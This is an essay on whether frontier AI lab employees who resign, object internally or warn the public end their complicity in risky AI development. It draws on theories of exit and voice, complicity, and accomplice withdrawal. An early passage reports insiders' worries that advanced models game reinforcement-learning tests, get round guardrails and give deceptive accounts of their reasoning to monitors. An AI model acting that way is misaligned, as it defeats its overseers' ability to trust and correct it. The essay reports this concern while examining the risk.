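# Whether leaving, objecting or warning ends an AI lab employee's complicity

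## Why AI lab employees ask whether to leave, object or warn

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees believe that the models they help build may cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Such an employee can resign, object inside the company, warn the public, or carry on. The choice raises a question about complicity, a person's responsibility for contributing to, or knowingly taking part in, a wrong that others do. Philosophers disagree about the basis of that responsibility, but complicity requires a principal wrong, the wrong to which the complicit person contributes. Here the principal wrong would be imposing an unjustified risk of catastrophe on everyone.

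Whether the labs are committing that wrong depends on how large the risk is and on what would happen if a given lab stopped, and colleagues disagree about both. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. They worried that an advanced model can learn to game reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, and get round its guardrails. The most advanced internal systems also reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people who monitor them. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training halted.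 Spokespeople for Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that safety concerns could slow their releases. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to tell how common either view is among the staff.

A shared view of the danger also doesn't settle what to do about it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. Two people still at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that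 AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. All three seem to hold similar views of the danger, but only Coxon left.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

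The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organisations and states recover from decline. Hirschman assumes that any organisation will sometimes get worse at what it does, and that managers can reverse many of these lapses if they notice soon enough. They can find out through what he calls exit and voice. Exit is when customers stop buying or members leave, and the fall in revenue or membership alerts the managers. Voice is when customers or members complain to the managers, to some higher authority or to anyone who will listen. Hirschman uses the word broadly, for any attempt to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping from it.

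Exit is usually easy for the person who leaves, but a firm that loses customers learns only that something is wrong, not what. Managers get no signal if nobody leaves, and the firm collapses before it can respond if everybody leaves at once. Hirschman therefore thought that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, whose leaving warns the managers, and inert ones, who stay and give the firm the time and money to recover.

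Voice takes more effort than leaving. A member has to work out what is wrong, say so, find allies and put up with the managers' irritation, with no assurance that things will improve. Someone who chooses voice gives up a certain escape for a chance of reform, which makes sense only if they expect to have some influence. In a 1981 survey of United States federal employees, reported in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), about 80 percent of respondents named efficacy as one of the two factors that most motivated them, while about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. These are stated motives, and government staff are very different from engineers at a private lab, but the ordering fits Hirschman's account.

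Exit and voice also affect each other. When leaving is easy, people have less reason to argue, but managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. A credible threat of exit can therefore strengthen voice before anyone has left.

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within five days and most of the old board left, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounted the following June. In Platformer's reading, most of the staff preferred a conventional startup to a slower and more cautious organisation, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. That may not have been everyone's motive. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and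 the company could not easily have replaced them all. A minority that fears catastrophe lacks that bargaining power, particularly when, as Platformer also noted, jobs at OpenAI remained highly sought after.

Hirschman uses "loyalty", the third term in his title, to mean an attachment that makes a member delay exit. He values it mainly because it supports voice, since people who could leave stay long enough to try to put things right. This depends on exit remaining possible, because even a loyal member's bargaining power comes partly from the chance that they might leave. Without loyalty, the members who care most about quality may leave first, so the organization loses its most forceful critics. But some loyal members never notice the organization's decline, so they don't complain.

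### Repairing the organisation and answering for one's part

Hirschman asks which combination of exit and voice repairs an organisation, whereas an employee worried about complicity asks what they are personally responsible for. Resigning may end the employee's contribution without repairing anything, because the lab fills the post and continues the training run. Objecting may repair something, for example by delaying a release or adding a test, but the objector still helps build models that they think nobody should build yet.

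The signals that Hirschman relied on are also weaker here. He wrote about organisations in decline, whose customers and members notice the decline because they suffer from it. A lab that imposes a risk on outsiders may be thriving by every measure its managers watch. In September 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. A manager would not learn from those figures about the fear that the product might kill everyone. When a researcher resigns, the lab loses a skilled worker and perhaps some reputation, but not a paying customer. The researcher does not escape the danger either. Hirschman recognised, in discussing public evils, that some harms reach people who have left the organisation that produces them.

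Movement between rivals can further weaken the pressure that exit puts on firms. Hirschman pointed out that when competing firms share the same defect, dissatisfied customers may simply circulate among them, so each firm gains the customers that the others lose and none is under enough pressure to change. Something similar may hold for AI researchers. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading labs, according to the Associated Press report in ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as an employee. If he is right that both companies are racing towards the same danger, then after the move he was still contributing to much the same wrong. Someone who thinks that a more careful lab at the frontier lowers the overall risk will see the founders'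 exit very differently, because it made such a lab possible. Hirschman's framework cannot show which view is right, because that depends on whether Anthropic's own work is part of the wrong.

### Three senses of discharge

People who ask whether resigning or speaking up "discharges" someone's responsibility may be asking whether it ends that person's contribution, counters what they have already contributed, or fulfills the duties their past contribution created.

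Suppose a chemist works at a plant that releases 10 kilograms of solvent a day into a river. She redesigns one of its processes, which raises output and increases the release to 15 kilograms a day. Some years later she realises that the solvent is getting into the wells of a village downstream.

She can stop contributing anything new to the harm by resigning, or by moving to a job at the plant that has nothing to do with the solvent. But the plant will still run the process she designed, and the river will still receive 15 kilograms a day. The extra 5 kilograms are her residual contribution, which is what a person's past work keeps adding after they have left.

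She can also offset what she has already contributed. If she designs a filter that catches 8 kilograms a day, the release falls to 7 kilograms, less than it was before she redesigned anything. She can do this without resigning, and she may have to stay to get the filter fitted. If the managers refuse, she might give an inspector the records that would force them to act, either while she still works at the plant or after she leaves.

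Her past contribution has also created duties. The solvent from earlier years is already in the wells. The families who drink from them can reasonably expect her to warn them, to tell them what she knows about the chemical, and perhaps to help pay for clean water. Neither her resignation nor the filter cancels that claim, and closing the plant would not either.

A chemist who added 5 kilograms and removed 8 may not have made up for her part in the eyes of the villagers who drank the water in the meantime. Her later reductions lower the future harm but do not remove what the earlier releases left behind, so a good record on countering cannot simply substitute for the duties she owes the village.

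The situation in a frontier lab is less clear-cut than the example. An inspector can weigh solvent, but nobody can measure one researcher's share of a risk that may never materialise. The catastrophe that some employees fear has not happened, so for now their past contributions seem to create duties to warn and prevent more than to compensate. The filter is also harder to separate from the process. Nolan notes that executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested that more powerful models are also better at following users' intentions most of the time, though the consequences can be more severe when they do not. If that is right, an afternoon's work making a model more obedient might both counter the danger and help the company sell a more powerful product. Whether the work counts as a filter or as another 5 kilograms would then depend on how the lab uses it.

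### Where whistleblowing fits

Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a form of voice in Hirschman's scheme. They define it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. On their account, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice and have to rely on informal power. They may also resign before speaking out and then try to change the organisation from outside, so exit and voice are compatible.

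Their definition of whistleblowing is wider than everyday usage because it includes complaints made within the organisation, although they acknowledge that other writers reserve the word for people who go outside. They also mention research suggesting that internal and external appeals may follow different courses and end differently. The distinction matters for AI employees because a lab can treat an argument with a manager very differently from a disclosure to a regulator. Internal dissent is voice addressed to colleagues, managers or the board. Whistleblowing raises its hardest problems when the audience is outside the company. A public warning is voice addressed to the public about a danger, whether or not it reveals anything secret.

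Near and Miceli exclude from whistleblowing any attempt to change legitimate practices, meaning those that members and society accept as within the organisation's authority. A member who merely dislikes a policy is another kind of dissenter. But they let the person who complains judge legitimacy, which is what people at the labs dispute. Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight according to ABC7 Los Angeles, passed judgement on a race that many readers already knew about. Someone who thinks the race illegitimate could call the posts whistleblowing, but "public warning" fits them without first settling whether the race is legitimate. The term also fits what David Robinson did when he quit his safety job at OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reported that he called for safeguards closer to those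 of nuclear power and aviation.

Near and Miceli also treat whistleblowing as a process. An observer decides whether a practice is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who complained. Some people complain internally first and go public only when nothing happens. The same employee may therefore pass through the positions below in turn.

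| | Silent | Speaks inside | Speaks publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Carries on with the work and keeps any doubts private | Objects to colleagues, managers or the board, or uses a company hotline | Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 |
| Leaves | Takes another job and gives no reason | Tells managers or the board why, and nobody else | Coxon, September 2026; Robinson, October 2026 |

Staying and speaking publicly has become much more common. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees across frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies.

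Some people do not fit neatly into the table. An employee who talks to a journalist anonymously reaches the public, but cannot back the complaint with a personal threat to leave, because the managers do not know who is speaking. An employee who refuses to work on one training run and transfers to another project stays at the company but stops contributing directly to that run, though their earlier code may still be part of it.

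## What makes an employee complicit

An employee who transfers away from a risky training run may or may not still be complicit in it, depending on what made them complicit to begin with. The charge has four premises, and someone who can reject any one of them can reject the charge:

1. The lab does wrong, by imposing an unjustified risk of catastrophe.
2. The employee contributes to that wrong or takes part in it.
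3. The employee knows this, or should know it.
4. The employee acts voluntarily.

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020), a paper on responsibility in AI development, lists much the same conditions for blaming a developer: moral agency, wrongdoing, causality, knowledge and freedom. It places the main difficulty in causality and knowledge. At a frontier lab, people dispute whether anyone has done wrong at least as much.

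### The main objection to each premise

An employee can deny that the lab does wrong. Cars, dams and aircraft endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and most people accept this where the benefits are large and the operators take reasonable care. A defender of frontier AI can likewise argue that advanced models may speed up medical research, make poor countries richer and help guard against other dangers, such as pandemics. Delay would then harm people too, including patients who die before a treatment arrives. If the chance of catastrophe is small and the lab tests its models carefully, its work may be permissible, and perhaps admirable.

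Another defence is that the danger is large but this lab does not add to it. If rivals would build the same systems with less care, a careful lab at the frontier might lower the total risk. Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic believed something like this.

If either defence succeeds, the employee has no complicity to end. *How Reasons Make Law*, an article in legal philosophy, argues in the case of citizens and their state that a charge of complicity assumes the acts are wrong, and that if they are good, people should want to be "complicit" in them. A researcher who resigned from such a lab to avoid complicity would have given up good work for no reason.

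A critic can answer that road users share the benefits of traffic and can claim damages after a crash, but nobody could compensate anyone for extinction. The defender can reply that cures for common diseases would also reach nearly everyone. Theories of complicity can't settle this dispute, because they assume there is a wrong to be complicit in. They matter to an employee who has weighed these defences and still thinks the lab does wrong.

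A small share of a very large risk can still be large, which is a reply to the usual objection that one employee's part is too small to count. If a training run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, or 4,000 for each of 2,000 employees if divided equally. But the risk may not divide this way. If the run would go ahead unchanged without a given employee, perhaps because the lab would hire someone else, that employee's presence adds nothing to the risk. A critic can then object instead that nobody can contribute to something that would have happened anyway.

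Well-informed people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which makes it harder to support the premise that an employee knows, or should know, that the lab does wrong.

An employee may say she did not act voluntarily because a mortgage, a visa or the prospect of losing equity left her no real choice. The clearest case of a forced contribution is a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. An engineer threatened with dismissal is under much weaker pressure. How far the threat of such losses excuses her depends on how serious they are and what she would be helping to do.

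### Taking part or making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his theory in *Complicity* (2000) for cases in which no individual's contribution seems to make a difference. One example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Some 8,000 airmen took part, and Kutz describes each one's contribution as too small to notice. If people were accountable only for the difference they made individually, almost none of the airmen would be accountable for the city they destroyed together.

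Kutz's answer centers on participatory intention, which Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) as an individual's intention to do a part in achieving a collective end. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, each purchase makes sense because both intend to have a picnic. Both can later say "we held the picnic", though neither held it alone. Kutz extends this to wrongs in his Complicity Principle, under which, if I intentionally take part in a group's wrong, I am accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

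Employees often deny that they had any such intention, and Kutz replies with two examples. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer products. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with it are enough to make him a participant. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Someone at a frontier lab who says "I only do safety research" or "I only do the hiring" would get the same reply.

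Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz's reply to Miriam depends too much on psychology. Kutz claims that Miriam could not plausibly keep believing her own disclaimer, but some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but cannot reject the rules that make up the game. By the same reasoning, a recruiter whose job is to find people to build frontier models cannot coherently describe that job as neutral matchmaking, even if she sincerely believes that it is.

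Hardly anyone at an AI lab intends a catastrophe, so it matters what complicity requires a participant to intend. Kutz's module engineer does not want land mines to injure anyone, so sharing the company's productive aim seems to be enough for complicity. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends the principle to people who knowingly participate, whether or not they succeed in making a causal contribution. That would settle most doubts about lab employees' intentions, but it may also make the canteen cook complicit, since the cook knows what the company makes too.

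The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that complicity always involves making a difference. Both principals (the people who commit a wrong themselves) and accomplices change what happens in the world, but accomplices do so through the principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer, and the person who hired him answers for procuring the killing. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) also allows that the principal may be a collective whose members are its accomplices. A lab and its staff would roughly fit this description.

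The obvious difficulty for Gardner is help that the wrongdoer did not need. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house anyway. The loan does not change the number of burglaries. Gardner replies that the lender has still added a burglary to which she contributed. She may also have prevented one to which she would have contributed nothing, but that does not cancel out the one she added, because she has to answer for her own contribution in a way that she does not have to answer for other people's. She can cite the burglary she prevented only as a justification, and only if preventing it was among her reasons for lending the tools. Gardner says much the same of the arms dealer who argues that somebody else would make the sale.

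Kutz and Gardner therefore agree about unnecessary help that the wrongdoer uses, but disagree about help that has no effect. Gardner holds that a failed attempt to assist may be wrong but is not complicity, just as a failed attempt at murder is not murder. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) replies that the potential to make a difference is enough in a particular case, and gives the example of someone who supplies a second set of burglary tools in case the first set breaks. His main case is the United States government lawyers whose memos gave legal cover for the abuse of detainees after 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and some may have happened before they wrote anything. Kutz thinks it would be wrong to let the lawyers off for that reason.

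The example of the lawyers strongly supports Kutz, but dropping causation altogether creates a problem. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013), which defends the causal condition, argues that holding someone to account for an event assumes that her actions and intentions help to explain why it occurred. Without that assumption, it is hard to see what the blame is for. The requirement for potential causation in Kutz's 2007 article partly answers this objection. It would cover a lab engineer whose backup system never had to run, and would probably exclude the cook.

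### Complicity as a matter of degree

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book of the same name, Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong. On their account, people who cooperate in a wrong are more than complicit, because as co-principals they share full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal role at all are not complicit, though they may have behaved badly in some other way.

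*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to fertility clinics that push extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who offers the treatments is complicit in the clinic's conduct, even if she doesn't share its commercial aims. A colleague who never offers them but knows what is going on and says nothing falls under what the paper calls acquiescence. An employee on a harmless product at a frontier lab might be in that colleague's position.

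Above the threshold, Lepora and Goodin treat blame as a matter of degree. The online commentary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act. BF is the badness of the principal wrong. RF is the person's responsibility for the contributing act, which depends on how voluntary it was, whether the person knew they were contributing, and whether they knew the principal's conduct was wrong. Culpable ignorance of either fact also counts. CF is the extent of the contribution, and SP is the extent to which the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

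The contribution factor is higher if the contribution is central to the wrong, close to it in the causal chain or hard to reverse, and if the contributor helped to make the plan. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if the wrong would have needed it only in some of the ways events could have gone. A backup assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin might have missed.

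The responsibility factor multiplies everything else in the formula, so the bank teller at gunpoint gets a blame score of zero. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame, but someone who does not share it can still be to blame under the first half of the formula. The same commentary describes a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but she did not join in that harm and may not be to blame for it.

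### An engineer, an alignment researcher and a recruiter

Three hypothetical employees work at a lab that we assume is doing wrong. The engineer keeps its largest training runs going. The alignment researcher thinks the lab is reckless and joined to reduce the danger, but her method for making models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. The recruiter has hired dozens of engineers and badly wants the lab to win the race, though she understands less about the danger than the other two.

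The scores below are invented. Responsibility, contribution and shared purpose are scored from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't specify a unit for badness, so the last three columns give the result for three values of badness.

| | RF | CF | SP | Blame if BF = 0.1 | Blame if BF = 1 | Blame if BF = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 6.72 |
| Alignment researcher | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 5.10 |
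| Recruiter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2.28 |

With badness at 1, the engineer's blame is (0.8 × 1 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.4), or 0.96. The recruiter is slightly more blameworthy than the researcher, because her enthusiasm outweighs her smaller contribution. At 10, the researcher is more blameworthy than the recruiter, and at 0.1, the recruiter is the most blameworthy of the three. Badness multiplies the contribution but not the shared purpose, so whether someone approved of the wrong matters less as the wrong gets worse.

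That may be a reasonable view of a catastrophe that could kill everyone, but it makes the ranking depend on a unit that nobody has fixed, which is awkward. If badness were zero, the formula would still assign blame for sharing the purpose of people who had done nothing wrong, so it makes sense only once somebody has established the principal wrong. In his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Hugo Slim calls the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people think through their situation. The example supports both judgements, because the numbers are arbitrary, but filling them in shows that two people who rank the recruiter and the researcher differently may be disagreeing about how bad the risk is.

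The engineer may not belong in the table. If the wrong is training a dangerous model, then running the training is part of committing it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people. The engineer's position looks similar, and if it is, "complicit" understates the engineer's role. The recruiter is an accomplice on any reading, because she contributes only through what other people go on to do.

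Kutz's principle gives no such ranking. The engineer and the recruiter both intend to do their part in the lab's project, so both are accountable for what the lab does, even though one is further from the technical work. The reply to Miriam seems to apply to the researcher too. She may say that her project is different from the lab's, but her method is useful only if the lab builds the model.

Gardner would look at what each person's help achieved. If the lab shelved the researcher's method, she did not assist the wrong through that work, though Kutz and Lepora and Goodin could still count it as a potential contribution. If the lab used the method to sell the model, she did assist. But Gardner would let her justify herself before deciding whether she was an accomplice. She can point to the accidents that her method was meant to prevent, because preventing them is why she does the work. The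 recruiter might point out that some of her hires went on to do safety research, but that was not why she hired them. So on Gardner's account the researcher might not be an accomplice, while the recruiter probably still is, even though she contributed less.

### Complicity in a risk that never materialises

An employee may be complicit in wrongdoing even if the feared catastrophe never happens. Suppose a ferry company sells 900 tickets for a boat built to carry 500, and a clerk who knows the limit sells half of them. The sea stays calm and everybody gets off safely. The clerk is not complicit in any drowning, because nobody drowned. But the company had exposed 900 people to serious danger for ticket money by the time the boat left the harbour, and the clerk seems complicit in that.

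If imposing a risk can be a wrong in itself, an employee can be complicit in it whether or not harm follows. The passengers can reasonably resent a risk they never agreed to and would have refused. Someone might object that they arrived as healthy as they left, so there was no wrong for the clerk to be complicit in. But few people would accept a safe arrival as a reason to let the company sell 900 tickets again the next day.

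All three theories can accommodate this. Kutz notes that the law convicts principals for attempts and regulatory violations that cause no harm, and he argues that it should not be stricter about causation for accomplices than for principals. Lepora and Goodin require only a potential contribution. Gardner says that failed assistance is not complicity, but the clerk's assistance did not fail, because she helped the company put too many people on a boat. His causal requirement applies to the wrong in question, and if that wrong is imposing the risk, it is already complete.

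Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes enabling a harm from facilitating it. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on drug policy, explains that facilitating a harm means making it more likely, as when someone tells a would-be murderer where he might find his victim. On that definition, an employee could also be complicit by doing work that makes a catastrophe more likely, though the example does not settle whether the person who helped the would-be murderer is complicit if he never acts.

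If the catastrophe happened, the employee would have more to answer for without having behaved any worse. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan separate the scope of a person's blame, meaning what they are to blame for, from its degree. They argue that luck affects the scope, while the degree is mostly within the person's control. In the ferry example, a storm would add the drownings to what the clerk has to answer for, though her decision to sell the tickets would be the same.

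An employee may also be complicit in less if her colleagues are innocent. *Being implicated*, a paper about guilt over outcomes, describes people who dump boat-paint solvent in a lake because a reliable source told them it was harmless. Adam dumps some too, but he knows it is toxic. The others pour in enough to kill the fish many times over, and Adam's small amount would have been harmless on its own. The paper suggests that people can fittingly resent Adam's recklessness but not blame him for the dead fish, because the rest of the group was not at fault. Suppose that most of a lab's staff sincerely and reasonably thought its models were safe, and one researcher knew they were dangerous but worked on them anyway. If the models caused a catastrophe, on this view she would be responsible for her own recklessness, but perhaps not for the catastrophe. This defence would fail if her colleagues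 had avoided thinking about the danger, because they would then be at fault too.

Also unlike the ferry, frontier AI has no safe limit stated by its builder, so nobody knows how large the risk is. Even a safe outcome would be little evidence of whether an employee had been complicit. Suppose someone thinks a project is equally likely to carry a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 percent to about 48 percent, because a safe outcome was likely either way. Employees therefore have to judge the risk on the evidence available when they do the work.

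### How an act can be complicit and still justified

Lepora and Goodin's book began with a question a young soldier asked Lepora after a medical information session in a war-torn country. He asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. According to Slim's review, she later asked herself whether her answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit. Even if it did, it may have been the right answer, since it could protect his victims from disease and she may have had no way to stop him.

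In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that a complicit contribution is wrong in itself but may be right overall if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. To them, complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", a phrase that Slim quotes. Their best-known example is Oskar Schindler, who protected more than a thousand Jews while contributing to the Nazi war effort, and they would still call him complicit.

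Philosophers call complicity blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts towards blame but other considerations may outweigh it. Stanbury and colleagues explain that a complicit doctor must respond meaningfully, for example by challenging the clinic's policy, reducing her own part in it, or explaining why she takes part while raising her concerns. Whether she is to blame overall depends on that response. The philosopher Michael Davis goes further and argues that complicity itself creates a duty to blow the whistle.

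Not everyone accepts this separation. Mellema argues that the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. Gardner leaves the order of the steps open but leans towards settling at least some questions of justification first, so that a person with a good enough reason never becomes an accomplice. The disagreement is partly about wording, since all of them could agree that Lepora gave the right answer. But the wording matters, because someone who was never complicit has nothing further to answer for, whereas someone whose complicity was justified may still owe the people harmed something, such as an explanation or help. Lepora and Goodin's wording seems better suited to an AI lab, because it allows that an employee might have been right to take the job and still have duties as a result.

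To justify her work, the alignment researcher would need reason to think that her method reduces the danger by more than the extra sales increase it, and that she could not achieve the same reduction without helping to build the model. Good intentions are not enough, because the lab sells her method whatever she intended. Gardner would add that these reasons must be part of why she does the work, so an engineer who took the job for the salary cannot adopt her justification after reading about it. She may also lose that justification without changing her work, if the lab starts using her method mainly to release models sooner.

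## What resignation ends and what it leaves in place

An employee who decides that her work at a frontier lab is complicit, and that nothing justifies it, can stop doing it. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short introduction to Hirschman's book, lists this as an advantage of exit, since people who leave a group need not "continue to be complicit in its actions". Resigning does seem to keep her from becoming complicit through further work, but it is less clear that it ends her complicity in the work she has already done, because the lab keeps that work.

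### What stops and what the lab keeps

Suppose the hypothetical training engineer, alignment researcher and recruiter all resign on the same day. They stop working for the lab, and they probably also stop intending to take part in its project. On Kutz's theory, that intention is what made them accountable for the project. But someone who leaves from exhaustion, or who keeps equity in the lab and hopes it will win, may share its aims as much as before.

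The lab still has the engineer's code, the researcher's method, the people the recruiter hired and the colleagues the three of them trained. It may also still benefit from their reputations. If the researcher was known for taking safety seriously, her years at the lab may have reassured customers and officials, who will probably stay reassured until someone tells them why she left.

These remaining contributions shrink at different rates. If the lab replaces a third of the engineer's remaining code each year, about 13 percent will be left after five years. If the recruiter hired 40 engineers and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, about 24 will still be there after the same period. The recruiter's job was further from the training runs than the engineer's, but more of her work remains. The researcher's method may outlast both, since an idea needs no maintenance, and other labs can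 use it too if she published it.

Lepora and Goodin's formula gives a rough picture of how much blame remains. The table covers a run that starts a year after the resignations. It sets the badness of the wrong at 1 and shared purpose at zero, because the employee has left. The responsibility scores are the same invented ones as before, and the figures for remaining contributions are also invented.

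| | Blame for the run if she stays | Contribution after leaving (CF) | Blame for the run after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Alignment researcher | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recruiter | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The engineer's blame falls by more than four-fifths, but the researcher's falls by only a third. She never shared much of the lab's purpose, so giving it up removes little of her blame, and her method keeps working after she leaves. The formula doesn't count any accidents the method prevents during the run, and those may matter more. The chemist's filter would also keep catching solvent after she resigned.

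Kutz and Gardner seem to disagree about whether an employee is complicit in runs that begin after she leaves. On Kutz's principle, she would be responsible for what the lab did while she belonged to it, but not for what it does later. On Gardner's account, someone who lends tools to a burglar has contributed to the burglary even if the two fall out before it happens. Gardner's account seems to fit better when a lab still runs a former employee's code, provided she could foresee this when she wrote it.

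If ending complicity means ceasing to contribute, resignation ends an employee's complicity only as far as future work is concerned, because her past work still contributes to the lab. Resigning may still be well worth doing, particularly for someone who would otherwise have added to those contributions for another five years. But it does not show that she has no part in what the lab does next.

### When criminal law lets an accomplice withdraw

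Section 2.06(6)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, sets out when someone who helped prepare a crime and then backed out escapes liability for it. She must end her complicity before the crime takes place. She must also deprive her help of all its effect, give the authorities a timely warning, or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime.

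In *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied a state law based on this rule to a high-school student who had agreed to keep watch while others stole mathematics exams. Formella and his friends began to feel that they were doing wrong and left the building without telling the thieves. He argued that his help lost its effect once he left. The court upheld his conviction because the thieves did not know he had gone, so they still had the encouragement that his promise had given them. He did not have to stop the theft, but he did have to tell them early enough for them to reconsider.

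The Code's drafters thought that what an accomplice must do to withdraw depends on the kind of help he gave. Someone who only encouraged a crime may be able to undo the encouragement by expressing disapproval in time. For someone who supplied weapons, announcing his withdrawal is not enough. The drafters insisted "that he get back the arms", in commentary that the New Hampshire Supreme Court quoted.

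English courts have ruled similarly. In *Regina v Becerra and Cooper* (1975), Becerra had given Cooper a knife during a burglary. When a tenant surprised them, Becerra called out that they should go and climbed through a window, and Cooper stabbed the tenant to death. The Court of Appeal held that withdrawing at that stage would have required something "vastly different and vastly more effective". Staying away is also not enough if the others don't know why. In *Regina v Rook* (1993), a man who had helped plan a murder did not turn up on the day, and the court held that his absence did not unequivocally communicate that he had withdrawn.

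Krebs (2024), in *Withdrawal from Attempts?*, finds that in the English cases, the more someone has contributed to a crime, the more she has to do to withdraw from it. She may only have to tell the others that she is out, or she may have to warn the victim or physically stop the crime. The judges in *Regina v Robinson* (2000) said that a person who had initiated a crime could withdraw from it only in exceptional circumstances. By analogy, a lab's founder would have to do much more to withdraw than a new junior engineer.

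The analogy also suggests that a lent reputation is easier to withdraw than code. The alignment researcher can take back much of the reassurance her name gave by saying publicly why she left. But the lab owns the engineer's code, so taking it back would probably be theft and deleting it would be sabotage, and nobody can make colleagues forget what they have learned. The engineer can therefore only give a warning or make some other proper effort.

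States differ on how effective an accomplice's efforts to prevent the crime must be. Hawaii adopted the Code's rule in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity*, but requires a "reasonable" effort. Under a related Hawaii rule on renouncing a crime, an effort is reasonable only if it would have prevented the crime in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Few people who resign from a lab could meet that standard. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability based upon behavior of another* (2020), a timely warning to the intended victim is enough. If a lab endangers everyone, the nearest equivalent would be a warning to the public.

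Some help fades without any such effort. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) recalls a 1672 case in which three men rode out together to rob travellers. One of them turned off down another road, and the law did not treat him as an accomplice to the robbery the others committed later that day. The Supreme Court said that help may have "faded to the point of mere background" by the time of the crime, and that this is a matter of degree. The rider had given his companions little except his company, which ended when he left, whereas Formella's promise still encouraged the thieves because they could not see that he had gone. After a few years, an engineer whose code the lab has entirely replaced may be in the rider's position, but the inventor of a training method that every later model uses is probably not.

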